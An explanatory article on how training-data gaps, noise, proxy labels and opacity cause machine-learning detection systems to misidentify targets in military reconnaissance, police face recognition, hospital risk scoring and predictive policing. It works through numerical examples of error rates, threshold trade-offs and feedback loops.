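# Why machine-learning systems misidentify people and objects in high-risk use: training data, noise and opacity

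## How a detection model works and where its errors matter most

A detection model is a program that takes data from a sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a microphone, and reports whether something of a given kind is present. Armed forces use such models to find tanks, ships and people. Police forces use related models to match a face on a recording with a photograph on file, and some schools and stadiums use detection models to raise the alarm when a visitor carries a gun. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, rather than from written rules, how to tell a tank from a lorry. Developers label each example with the right answer, and the program adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its own answers match the labels. The method works well on inputs that resemble the examples, but on other inputs it can fail in ways the developers did not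 foresee.

How much a failure matters depends on what people do with the output. A phone that labels a photo of a fox as a dog harms nobody. In the everyday sense, a use is high-risk when a wrong output can deprive someone of life, liberty or essential help, as when a missile hits the wrong house, the police arrest the wrong man, or an ambulance passes by a patient who needs it. The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" in a narrower legal sense, for categories of system listed in the Act. Military targeting is the clearest case, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025) single it out for that reason in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

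### From sensor to decision

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a hypothetical case and a mock-up of the screen, not a trial at sea. The researchers work for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, and the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute. In their example, a submarine scans the horizon with a camera on its mast. Software finds three vessels in the picture and labels two of them civilian, but reaches no clear answer on the third.

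How the system classifies that third vessel depends on pictures of ships collected long before the voyage. For the part of the software that finds vessels, Anneken and colleagues suggest public collections such as the Singapore Maritime Dataset. The part that sorts vessels into types used examples from the 20 best-represented classes in the Jane's Fighting Ships database. Any such collection may lack objects that the system will later have to identify, and the Jane's examples apparently included no whaling boats.

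Each picture also needs a label, which is the answer the model is trained to reproduce. A wrong label introduces a mistake into everything that follows. Often the label is also only a stand-in for what one wants to know. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an early attempt to sort failures by the step at which they enter, gives the example of using "arrested" in place of "committed a crime".

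Next, during training, the program compares its answers with the labels and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. It may come to rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer, as a gun-like shape on the bow tends to accompany a warship. Developers hold back some of the examples to test the finished model, but if those come from the same collection as the training data, a good result is little evidence of how the model will perform in other seas or on other ships. Suresh and Guttag distinguish between the development population, from which the examples come, and the use population, which the system encounters in service and which may be different.

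In use, the sensor limits what a model can distinguish. In another scenario from Anneken and colleagues, an airborne camera covers several square kilometres and shows moving objects so small that software has to classify them mainly by size. Children playing and men burying a bomb may both appear as a group of slow-moving dots.

At sea the picture is better, and the model gives the third vessel a score for each class it was trained on. "Training ship", which Anneken and colleagues count as a rather civilian class, gets 28%, and "patrol boat", a military class, gets 20%. Both labels are wrong because the vessel is a whaler, but a model of this kind can only assign classes from its training data. A score of 28% also need not mean that the model is right in 28% of such cases.

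The software raises an alert when a score reaches a set threshold. Suresh and Guttag treat choosing this threshold as a separate decision that developers make after the model is complete. A low threshold gives the user too many alerts, and a high one makes the software miss real targets. An alert can also mislead the user if it shows a red box around an object without showing how weak the score was.

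In the submarine, neither class stands out and a warning appears. The officer opens a view that colours the parts of the image that raised each score most. Seeing that the bow counted towards the military label, the officer zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. An officer under pressure might have skipped these checks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question, and considers it particularly pronounced in stressful settings such as combat.

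The last step is action, when the officer orders the submarine to dive to avoid colliding with the whaler. Even a correct identification can lead to a wrong act at this step, for instance when the picture is an hour old and civilians have since moved into the area. The ICRC adds that when several systems feed into one another, an error in one can spread through an entire planning process.

The case ends well because Anneken and colleagues chose a photograph for which the classifier's two scores were low and close together. One photograph cannot show how often this warning would appear when an officer needs it. If the harpoon had raised the "patrol boat" score to 80%, the software would presumably have called the whaler a warship without any warning, and the officer would have had less reason to check.

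### Two kinds of error, three rates

A false positive is an alert on something that is not the target, and a false negative is a target that raises no alert. People use three different rates to report how often these errors happen, and easily confuse them. Suppose that analysts give a model 100 images of vehicles, of which 20 show tanks, and the model flags 26 of them as tanks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
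|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 8 (false positives) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of tanks that trigger an alert, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of other vehicles that trigger an alert, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 18 out of 26, or 69%.

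Almost one in three of the vehicles on the analyst's list is not a tank. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise this model with "90% detection, 10% false positives", and many buyers would wrongly take that to mean that nine alerts in ten are correct. Precision is the measure that matters to the person who has to act on an alert and to whoever is in the vehicle. It falls when tanks are rarer among the images, even if the model's detection rate and false positive rate stay the same.

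Now suppose the analysts raise the threshold, and the model flags only 15 tanks and 2 other vehicles. Precision rises to 88% and the false positive rate falls to 2.5%. But the model now misses five tanks instead of two, so the detection rate drops to 75%. As long as some lorries score higher than some tanks, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and whoever sets it decides which kind to have more of.

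Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on how the model is used and what it is meant to find. A submarine crew that mistakes a warship for a fishing boat risks its own life, while the opposite mistake risks the lives of the fishermen. The ICRC suggests that armed forces could build tools to recognise civilians, or the emblems that mark hospitals and ambulances, and warn troops of their presence. For these tools the false negative is the deadly error, because if the tool misses a family, the user may think the street is empty.

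### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

A person may or may not be involved between the alert and the attack. A decision support system is software that analyses data and makes recommendations, while a person formally decides. *What are LAWS?*, an explainer on lethal autonomous weapons systems from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the simplest version as vision software that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Larger systems, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, combine many sources of data. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It need not involve machine learning, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

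If an autonomous weapon produces a false positive by identifying a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. The same error in a decision support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The precautions therefore differ. For autonomous weapons, Blanchard and Bruun describe limits that people set in advance on target types, area and duration, and ways to intervene during the attack. For decision support systems, users need to be able to challenge, correct or disregard the output.

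Decision-support systems carry risks too, partly because they are used at more stages than autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, whereas decision support can help to list targets beforehand, track them, and assess the damage afterwards. A system that ranks potential targets influences which ones its user looks at, and reviewers cannot correct a missed alert because they never see it. The human decision may also add little scrutiny. The ICRC describes a person who launches an attack solely on the software's output as a "human rubber stamp", although it accepts that careful use of such tools may reduce harm to civilians.

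The same system can also fall into both categories, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the classification must depend on how a force configures and commands a system.

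In September 2026, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms, agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The chair of the expert group behind the text explained that its working characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. By that standard, a Patriot battery would seem to count as autonomous even while its crew keeps it in manual mode, unless one of the text's exceptions applies. The definition is still unsettled in law. In November, the same states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.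 Because these talks concern autonomous weapons, they leave out most decision support systems.

### Three weaknesses

Three weaknesses cause much of what goes wrong between sensor and decision. Training data may lack the people, objects and conditions that a system will encounter, or may carry labels that reflect past prejudices and guesses. When the input is noisy or the target is rare, false positives multiply and can outnumber correct alerts. A modern model computes its output from so many internal numbers that neither its users nor its makers can readily check why it produced a particular alert.

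The remedies also differ, even among data problems. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many smiling women. She adds pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague has a model that rates job applicants and marks women down. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes, because his labels are ratings by human assessors who had marked women down themselves, and the added ratings repeat that pattern.

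Opacity has also become a diplomatic issue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticizes the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the September text after Russia, the United States and others pressed for changes. Part of the idea seems to survive, since the chair, presenting the text in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of such weapons.

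### Why the evidence is mostly civilian

Armed forces publish few tests of their detection systems, so most of the available measurements come from civilian uses such as face recognition, medical imaging and gun detection. Much of this evidence also applies to military systems. The three rates work the same way for a tumour as for a tank, and any gaps in a model's training data remain whoever uses it.

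Error rates measured in testing are a poor guide to performance elsewhere, especially in war, where the target has an interest in defeating the model. Unlike tumours, armies change their appearance in response to detection software. The ICRC warns that training data can rapidly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side keeps adapting its tactics and uses deliberate deception. Some civilian systems face a milder version of this problem, as when a man hides a gun under his coat. When UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, released a report by Arthur Holland Michel in 2021, it said that one cannot always expect an autonomous system to perform in real use as it did in testing.

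Armed forces also get less feedback on a model's errors than hospitals or police do. A hospital can check the model's answer against a biopsy, and a person arrested on a false match can produce an alibi. After an air strike, the evidence may be under rubble in territory the attacker does not control, and the people killed cannot dispute the identification. A force that never learns of a false positive may count the strike as a success and add the wrong label to its next set of training data.

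Military error rates may well be higher than civilian ones, but military analysts sometimes have better sensors and several independent sources to compare. Without public tests, outsiders cannot tell which rate is higher.

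## Gaps in the training data

The classifier in the submarine example could not name the whaler, apparently because its training pictures included no whaling boats. More often, a collection includes only a few examples of something, or many that all show it from the same angle. A model trained on such a collection can pass its tests and still fail on whatever the collection covers poorly.

### Why models fail on rare cases

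Training reduces the average error over all the examples, not the error on each kind of example. Take an invented case in which developers train a tank detector on 1,000 pictures of vehicles, 950 from the side and 50 from above. The program then minimises

*average error = 0.95 × error on side views + 0.05 × error on views from above*

A gain of one percentage point on the side views offsets a loss of 19 points on the views from above. When a model cannot do well on both, training therefore favours the side views.

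An average score can hide a gap in the training data. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of side views and 30% of views from above. If both the training and test pictures are 95% side views and 5% views from above, it scores 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 92%, on the test. A second model that gets 92% of the side views and 80% of the views from above scores about 91%. A buyer who compares only the averages will pick the first model, which will be right 30% of the time if she mounts it on a drone that looks straight down.

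Many current models are large enough to fit every training picture, including the 50 rare ones. But many different rules for telling tanks from lorries would fit those 50 pictures, perhaps of four or five vehicles in one yard, and most of those rules fail on other vehicles. The model mostly relies on patterns it learned from the side views. From the side, a long thin shape jutting out in front of the hull is a good sign of a tank. From above, a crane lorry with its boom lowered also has such a shape and triggers an alert, while a tank with its gun turned to the rear may not.

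The score does not necessarily drop when a picture has few similar examples in the training data, because ordinary training does not link the two. The score depends on how strongly the learned features appear in the picture, and a boom may match the pattern for a gun barrel very well.

### When the data in use are different

A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. One military example is a US Air Force experiment, though it is old and thinly documented. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the service, described it in 2021 in remarks reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program did well under ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile.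 The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which of these changes caused the failure. Defense One gives neither the number of images nor the definition of a correct answer, and the program is several generations older than today's models, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of how targeting software performs now. The failure is still consistent with a gap in the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that models become brittle when their training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others.

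Essex Police used live face recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes two tests of the technology at the same threshold. In a laboratory evaluation, it recognised 89% of the people it should have. It recognised 50.7% in a field trial in which the police sent paid actors past the cameras and the University of Cambridge analysed the results. Cameras, software versions or watchlists may also have differed between the tests, so street conditions may not explain the whole drop. The system missed more people in the field trial, but false matches stayed extremely rare.

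Essex Police had earlier justified its planned threshold with a laboratory result for another company's software, which the Metropolitan Police uses. Scores from different models are not on a common scale, so that result was not evidence about the Essex system.

Shifts also build up over time, especially in a long war. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that during a conflict the number of people with disabilities may grow and civilians may change how they move around. A model trained on the pre-war population would fit the survivors less and less well, even if the enemy did not try to deceive it.

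In *How AI learns, and what it misses*, an essay on humanitarian uses of AI, Haas (2025) notes that open data collections favour digitally connected areas and so give more weight to American and European views of the world. Models built on these collections tend to perform worse for remote or linguistically diverse communities, where aid agencies and armies often operate.

### Learning the background instead of the object

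A model can learn the wrong thing even from plentiful data. In what researchers call shortcut learning, it relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the gun-like shape on a warship's bow or the background.

If an army collects radar images of tanks in a gravel yard and of lorries in a wet meadow, a model can learn to sort the images by the ground instead of the vehicles, because gravel and wet grass reflect radar differently. The model may score close to 100% on held-back images from the same two sites, but it will classify a tank in a meadow as a lorry. Ten thousand more images collected the same way would only strengthen the link between ground and vehicle. Moving half of the tanks to the meadow and half of the lorries to the yard would help much more, because the ground would no longer indicate the type of vehicle.

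Developers can look for such a shortcut by erasing the vehicles and running the model on the bare ground. With two equally common classes, guessing gets 50% right, so a result of 85% would mean that the ground alone is usually enough for the model to pick the right class. This test does not measure how much the model relies on the ground when a vehicle is in view. For that, developers can paste each vehicle onto the ground from the other class's images and count how many answers change, though clumsy pasting can itself confuse the model.

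Human analysts also use an object's surroundings to identify it, and they rightly expect to find ships on water. But if a model has mostly learned to recognize gravel yards instead of tanks, an enemy can easily hide its tanks by parking them elsewhere.

SIPRI gives the example of skewed news coverage that puts more pictures of dark-skinned than white-skinned terrorists on the internet. A model trained on those pictures may associate dark skin with threat and be more likely to identify Black people as threats. Haas describes a similar risk in aid work, where satellite images, phone records and social media posts may cluster in regions that journalists and donors have already visited. A model trained on such data could rate a region as urgent because it has received attention before, whether or not its people need more help. Both warnings are plausible, but neither SIPRI nor Haas reports a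 measured effect.

### Unequal errors in face recognition

Some of the most detailed recent measurements of differences between groups of people come from the British police. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, published that December.

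The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports the full test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It ran photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from actors' agencies and the police cadets, against about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,513 searches, the collection included another picture of the same volunteer, and the detection rate is the share of these searches that returned it. In 3,914 searches, the collection had no other picture of the volunteer, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned anyone with a score above the threshold.

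| False positive rate by threshold | Volunteers | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 51 | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 53 | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 82 | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 86 | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
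| *Everyone* | 401 | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| *Detection rate, everyone* | 401 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in one of every ten searches for Black women who were not on file, and in none of the searches for white men. The rate also varied by age, from 5.2% for people in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41. The rate for Black women was close to a hundred times the rate for white women, but this ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for white women represents so few false matches that one more would change the ratio a great deal. The figure for Black women is also uncertain by several percentage points, but there is little serious doubt that the groups differ.

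At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappeared, but the miss rates became unequal across racial groups. The software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

Part of the inequality arises because the same threshold applies to everyone. Asian volunteers apparently drew higher scores for both right and wrong matches, so any given threshold was laxer for them. At thresholds where each group's detection rate is about 99%, the false positive rate is 0.2% for Asian volunteers (at a threshold of 0.85), 2.4% for white volunteers (at 0.75) and 5.5% for Black volunteers (at 0.80). These numbers are rough, but they suggest that the software is worse at telling Black faces apart, while much of the problem for Asian faces comes from the shared threshold. Separate thresholds would require the police to sort suspects by ethnicity before each search, which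 would be hard to defend.

The National Physical Laboratory measured errors but did not trace them to their causes. A shortage of Black women among the training faces could explain them. The laboratory put about 30,000 photographs for each of the six groups into the collection that the software searched, so an excess of Black women there would not explain the errors.

The list of candidates also depends on whose pictures the police submit, since most false matches belong to the same group as the person in the picture. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. It concluded that the mix of pictures can affect the make-up of the list more than the algorithm's bias does. However, a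 Black woman's picture is still far more likely than a white man's to produce a false match.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council would not say which threshold the police use. The Home Office does say that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results. It also says that the software is more likely to list some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". If the threshold is 0.80 or lower, at least one in ten searches for Black women who are not on file returns a wrong match.

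Private companies have made comparable errors. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, false matches at a US store chain led to confrontations with customers and the search of an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred the chain from using face recognition in its stores for five years and noted that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

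### Two routes to harm in war

SIPRI distinguishes two ways in which a targeting system's bias against some group can harm civilians. The system may misidentify a person or object as a lawful target, or it may fail to detect a protected person or object near the target.

Misidentification is especially likely where fighters wear no uniform, because developers then have to describe the enemy by behaviour. If the training data depict enemy fighters as groups of young men with weapons, the model may also select men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. Bruun and Bo, researchers at the institute, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. A model that looks for temporary command centres may also mistake a building hosting a religious gathering for one if its training data include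 few local customs.

A failure to detect civilians affects a different part of the planning. Suppose a commander has correctly identified a military target and uses software to estimate how many civilians are nearby. If the training pictures included nobody in a wheelchair, the software may not count people in wheelchairs. If it uses phone activity to infer where civilians are, it will undercount people without phones. The commander then weighs the attack against a civilian count that is too low. Checking the target's identity would not reveal the error, because no civilian has been mistaken for a fighter.

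Models can also miss fighters, such as women when all the combatants in the training pictures were men. SIPRI sets such cases aside because it considers them a military problem, not a humanitarian one. Its analysis draws on the literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It explains how these harms could occur but not how often they do, and nobody outside the armed forces can say which cause kills more people.

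Aid agencies can also miss civilians, even where no weapon is involved. Haas explains that the records used to train models to predict needs may omit people who are poorly connected, hard to reach or outside formal systems. War makes this worse by destroying the infrastructure that produces the records. In a hypothetical example, an agency uses phone records to estimate how many displaced people have arrived in each of two towns. Both have received 10,000, but 80% of the arrivals in one town carry a phone, compared with 20% in the other. If the agency allocated food by these estimates without correcting for phone ownership, it would send four times as much to the town with more phones.

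Such an error can also perpetuate itself, because people in a community that an agency overlooks may lose trust and stop taking part in surveys, leaving the next model with even less information about them. Haas argues that such models can be judged fairly only against what an agency would otherwise use, and existing methods also suffer from missing data and human error. She does not conclude that agencies should give up the models.

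### How far the remedies go

The easiest remedy is reweighting, in which developers make each rare example count for more in the average. In the tank case, they would count each view from above 19 times. This helps if training had improved the model on the other views by making it worse on these. It helps much less if a large model already fits all 50 pictures, because 19 times an error of almost zero is still almost zero. Reweighting also magnifies the effect of any wrong label among the 50, and it cannot add examples of a vehicle that is missing from the data.

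Synthetic images can supply missing training data, at least in principle. Defense One reported in 2021 that researchers were increasingly relying on artificial pictures and video generated from real data. With a good computer model of a missile, developers could produce thousands of overhead views without flying over a real one. But the pictures vary only in ways their makers thought of, and small differences from real sensor data create a new distribution shift. To find out whether the pictures had helped, developers would need to test the trained system on real overhead images, which were scarce to begin with.

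Collecting more real data is the most direct remedy. Makers of self-driving cars can photograph more pedestrians, but armed forces cannot easily photograph an adversary's missiles from every side. Collecting data on civilians can put them at risk. Bruun and Bo favour data that represent the people in the area of operations, but warn that gathering such data may mean more surveillance of those people. Aid agencies are generally bound to collect no more personal data than they need, because in a conflict a list of names and locations can endanger everyone on it. If the data cannot be made good enough, the remaining option is to restrict how the system is used. Bruun and Bo would confine autonomous weapons to situations that do not require judging people, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians.

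The British police tried a higher threshold, which needs no new data. In the laboratory test, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2% and lowered the overall detection rate only from 99.0% to 97.4%. In practice, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, according to police documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the police chiefs reversed the change within weeks.

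The contrast is probably due to another distribution shift. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, whereas CCTV images score lower even when the match is correct, so a higher threshold discards many correct matches. Some of the lost leads must also have been false. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, on a 2026 report by the police inspectorate, says that both false positives and successful matches fell. Without counts of each, nobody can tell whether the police lost mostly correct matches or mostly false matches to innocent people.

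A better model offers the largest measured gain. The software in the police database dates from 2020, and its maker has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has chosen a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' photographs (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025). Every correct match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale and every wrong one at most 3,051, so any threshold between those values gave no errors for any group.

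A much smaller inequality reappears at other settings. When the threshold was low enough to produce false positives in 2% of searches overall, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, a difference that chance could explain. Because the photographs were the same, the faces and lighting alone cannot explain the old software's much larger gap. Better training data or a better design may account for the improvement, but the test cannot separate their effects.

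A perfect result on this test also does not guarantee a perfect result in use. Even if all 3,914 searches had been independent, a system with a false positive rate as high as about one in 1,300 could still have made no errors. The searches were not independent, because each volunteer appeared in several pictures. The police database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection, so each search has many more chances of finding a close resemblance. In the laboratory's test of the software behind the Essex system, making the watchlist ten times as long raised the false positive rate from 0.002% to 0.017%. The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may therefore close when the collection grows to 19 million faces and the pictures come from CCTV. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. When the inspectorate reported later that year, the new national system was not yet in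 place, and the inspectors asked for it by December 2027.

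## Labels drawn from past decisions

More data can help a model that has seen too few pictures of tanks from above, but it cannot help when the labels are wrong in a consistent direction. In Suresh and Guttag's example, the labels were assessments of job applicants, and the assessors had marked women down.

Random mistakes do much less damage. If a tired analyst mislabels one lorry in twenty, the model still has nineteen similar lorries with the right label, and its scores for lorries stay low. Consistent mistakes do not cancel out in this way. Take two invented villages, in each of which 10% of the adults belong to an armed group. An army's analysts recognise all of these members, but they also wrongly label 2% of the civilians in the first village and 12% of the civilians in the second as members. The share of adults with a "member" label is then

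*first village: 10% + 2% × 90% = 11.8%*

*second village: 10% + 12% × 90% = 20.8%*

A model trained on these labels will rate people from the second village as nearly twice as dangerous as people from the first, although the villages are the same. With 1,000 records from the second village, the estimate would usually fall within 2.5 percentage points of 20.8%, and with 100,000 records, within a quarter of a point. The extra data make the estimate match the analysts' opinion more closely but don't move it toward the true rate of 10%.

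### When the label measures something else

A proxy is a stand-in label, such as "arrested" for "committed a crime". *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, since insurers record costs and sick people's care generally costs more.

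In data on almost 50,000 patients at one large hospital, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had less access to care and less reason to trust it. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients, even though it did not use race as an input. At the score that automatically put a patient into the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while white patients had 3.8.

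Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores were Black. When it was the number of chronic illnesses that flared up during the year, the share was 26.7%. This second group accounted for 12.1% of the hospital's spending, compared with 16.5% for the first, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer the cost label.

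Doctors could also enrol patients on their own judgement, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%.

Armies need proxies too, because no sensor detects whether someone belongs to an armed group. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) warn that bias may arise when developers use age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status.

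### Outcomes known only for some

Even when a label measures the right thing, past decisions may determine which cases have one. When a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody finds out whether he would have returned for trial, so a model that predicts missed trials can learn only from defendants who were released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate it, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and auditing.

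*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem in a short formula:

*Y = Z × Y\**

Here Y\* is the true outcome, Z is 1 if someone checked the case and 0 if nobody did, and Y is the outcome on file. In another invented case, 4% of the cars on each of two roads carry weapons. Soldiers randomly search half of the cars on the north road and a tenth of those on the south road. The files show weapons in 2% of the northern cars and 0.4% of the southern ones. If a developer treats every unsearched car as weapon-free, her model will rate the north road as five times as dangerous as the south road.

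She could use only the searched cars, where the rate is 4% on both roads, but this works because the soldiers chose cars at random. Real soldiers are more likely to stop drivers who look nervous. If the files do not record nervousness, the searched cars are a poor guide to the rest.

Statisticians often correct for uneven checking by giving more weight to checked cases that resemble unchecked ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here, even when the files contain everything the decision-maker knew. If soldiers never search ambulances, for example, there are no searched ambulances to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree, but any prejudice that all the experts share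 would also enter the labels.

Military records have the same gap. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a list of past targets may be accurate but still skewed if a force watched some places or groups more closely than others. Armed cells in the places it ignored would be missing from the list.

### Suspicion recorded as fact

At the checkpoint, every weapon on file was real, but other records contain only a suspicion, which a later user may mistake for fact. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets.

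Suppose an air strike kills ten men, four of them fighters, and the attacking force records all ten as combatants because they were of military age. A model trained on this record will treat whatever the six civilians had in common, such as visits to the same market, as a sign of a combatant. Anyone who checks the strike against the record will find a precision of 100%, when the true figure is 40%.

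There are similar doubts about the labels used to train Lavender, Israel's system for rating people in Gaza as suspected militants. Even a record that was once correct can mislead when it is out of date, as in the case of Minab in Iran.

### When outputs shape the next data

A model's output can also influence the labels used to train the next model. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to direct patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded incidents, and only incidents the patrol sees are recorded. The next 100 recorded incidents therefore all come from the first district, making the totals 160 and 40. The first district's share of the record has risen from 60% to 80%, and it will keep rising towards 100%.

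*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less extreme rule, under which the chance that the patrol visits a district equals that district's share of the recorded incidents. If the two districts have equal crime and the record starts at 60 incidents to 40, the patrol spends an average of four days in ten in the second district, and the expected split after 100 more incidents is 120 to 80. Over time, the first district's share settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, most likely between 50% and 70%, rather than running away to 100%. Nothing pulls the share back to 50%, so a chance imbalance in the early records can become permanent.

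Under this rule, the runaway loop appears when crime rates differ between the districts. If a patrol has a 10% chance of encountering a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second district, though this can take a very long time. If both districts start with 50 records, the equations imply that the second will receive 60% of the patrols after roughly 7,200 recorded incidents, but 90% only after more than a trillion.

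The loop is much faster when the districts differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. Over 1,000 days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to one neighbourhood, although it had only 56.7% of the crime in the two areas. Crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where patrols go, weakened the loop but did not remove it.

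The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to the first district, the police drop 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the second. With equal crime, both districts then contribute equally to the record, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought each district's share of patrols close to its true share of crime. It would not help in the simpler example, where the second district never receives a patrol and so has no new incidents to keep. That example may be closer to some real software, since Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol, a commercial program, as sending officers to the areas with the highest predicted crime. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, which is doubtful.

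### Why a test can miss the fault

Developers usually test a model on labels from the same source as the training labels, so the test repeats any errors in those labels. Suppose a model raises 1,000 alerts and 900 of them match the labels. The developers report a precision of 90%. If 15% of those 900 labels are wrong and the other 100 alerts are all false, only 765 alerts are correct, and the true precision is 76.5%.

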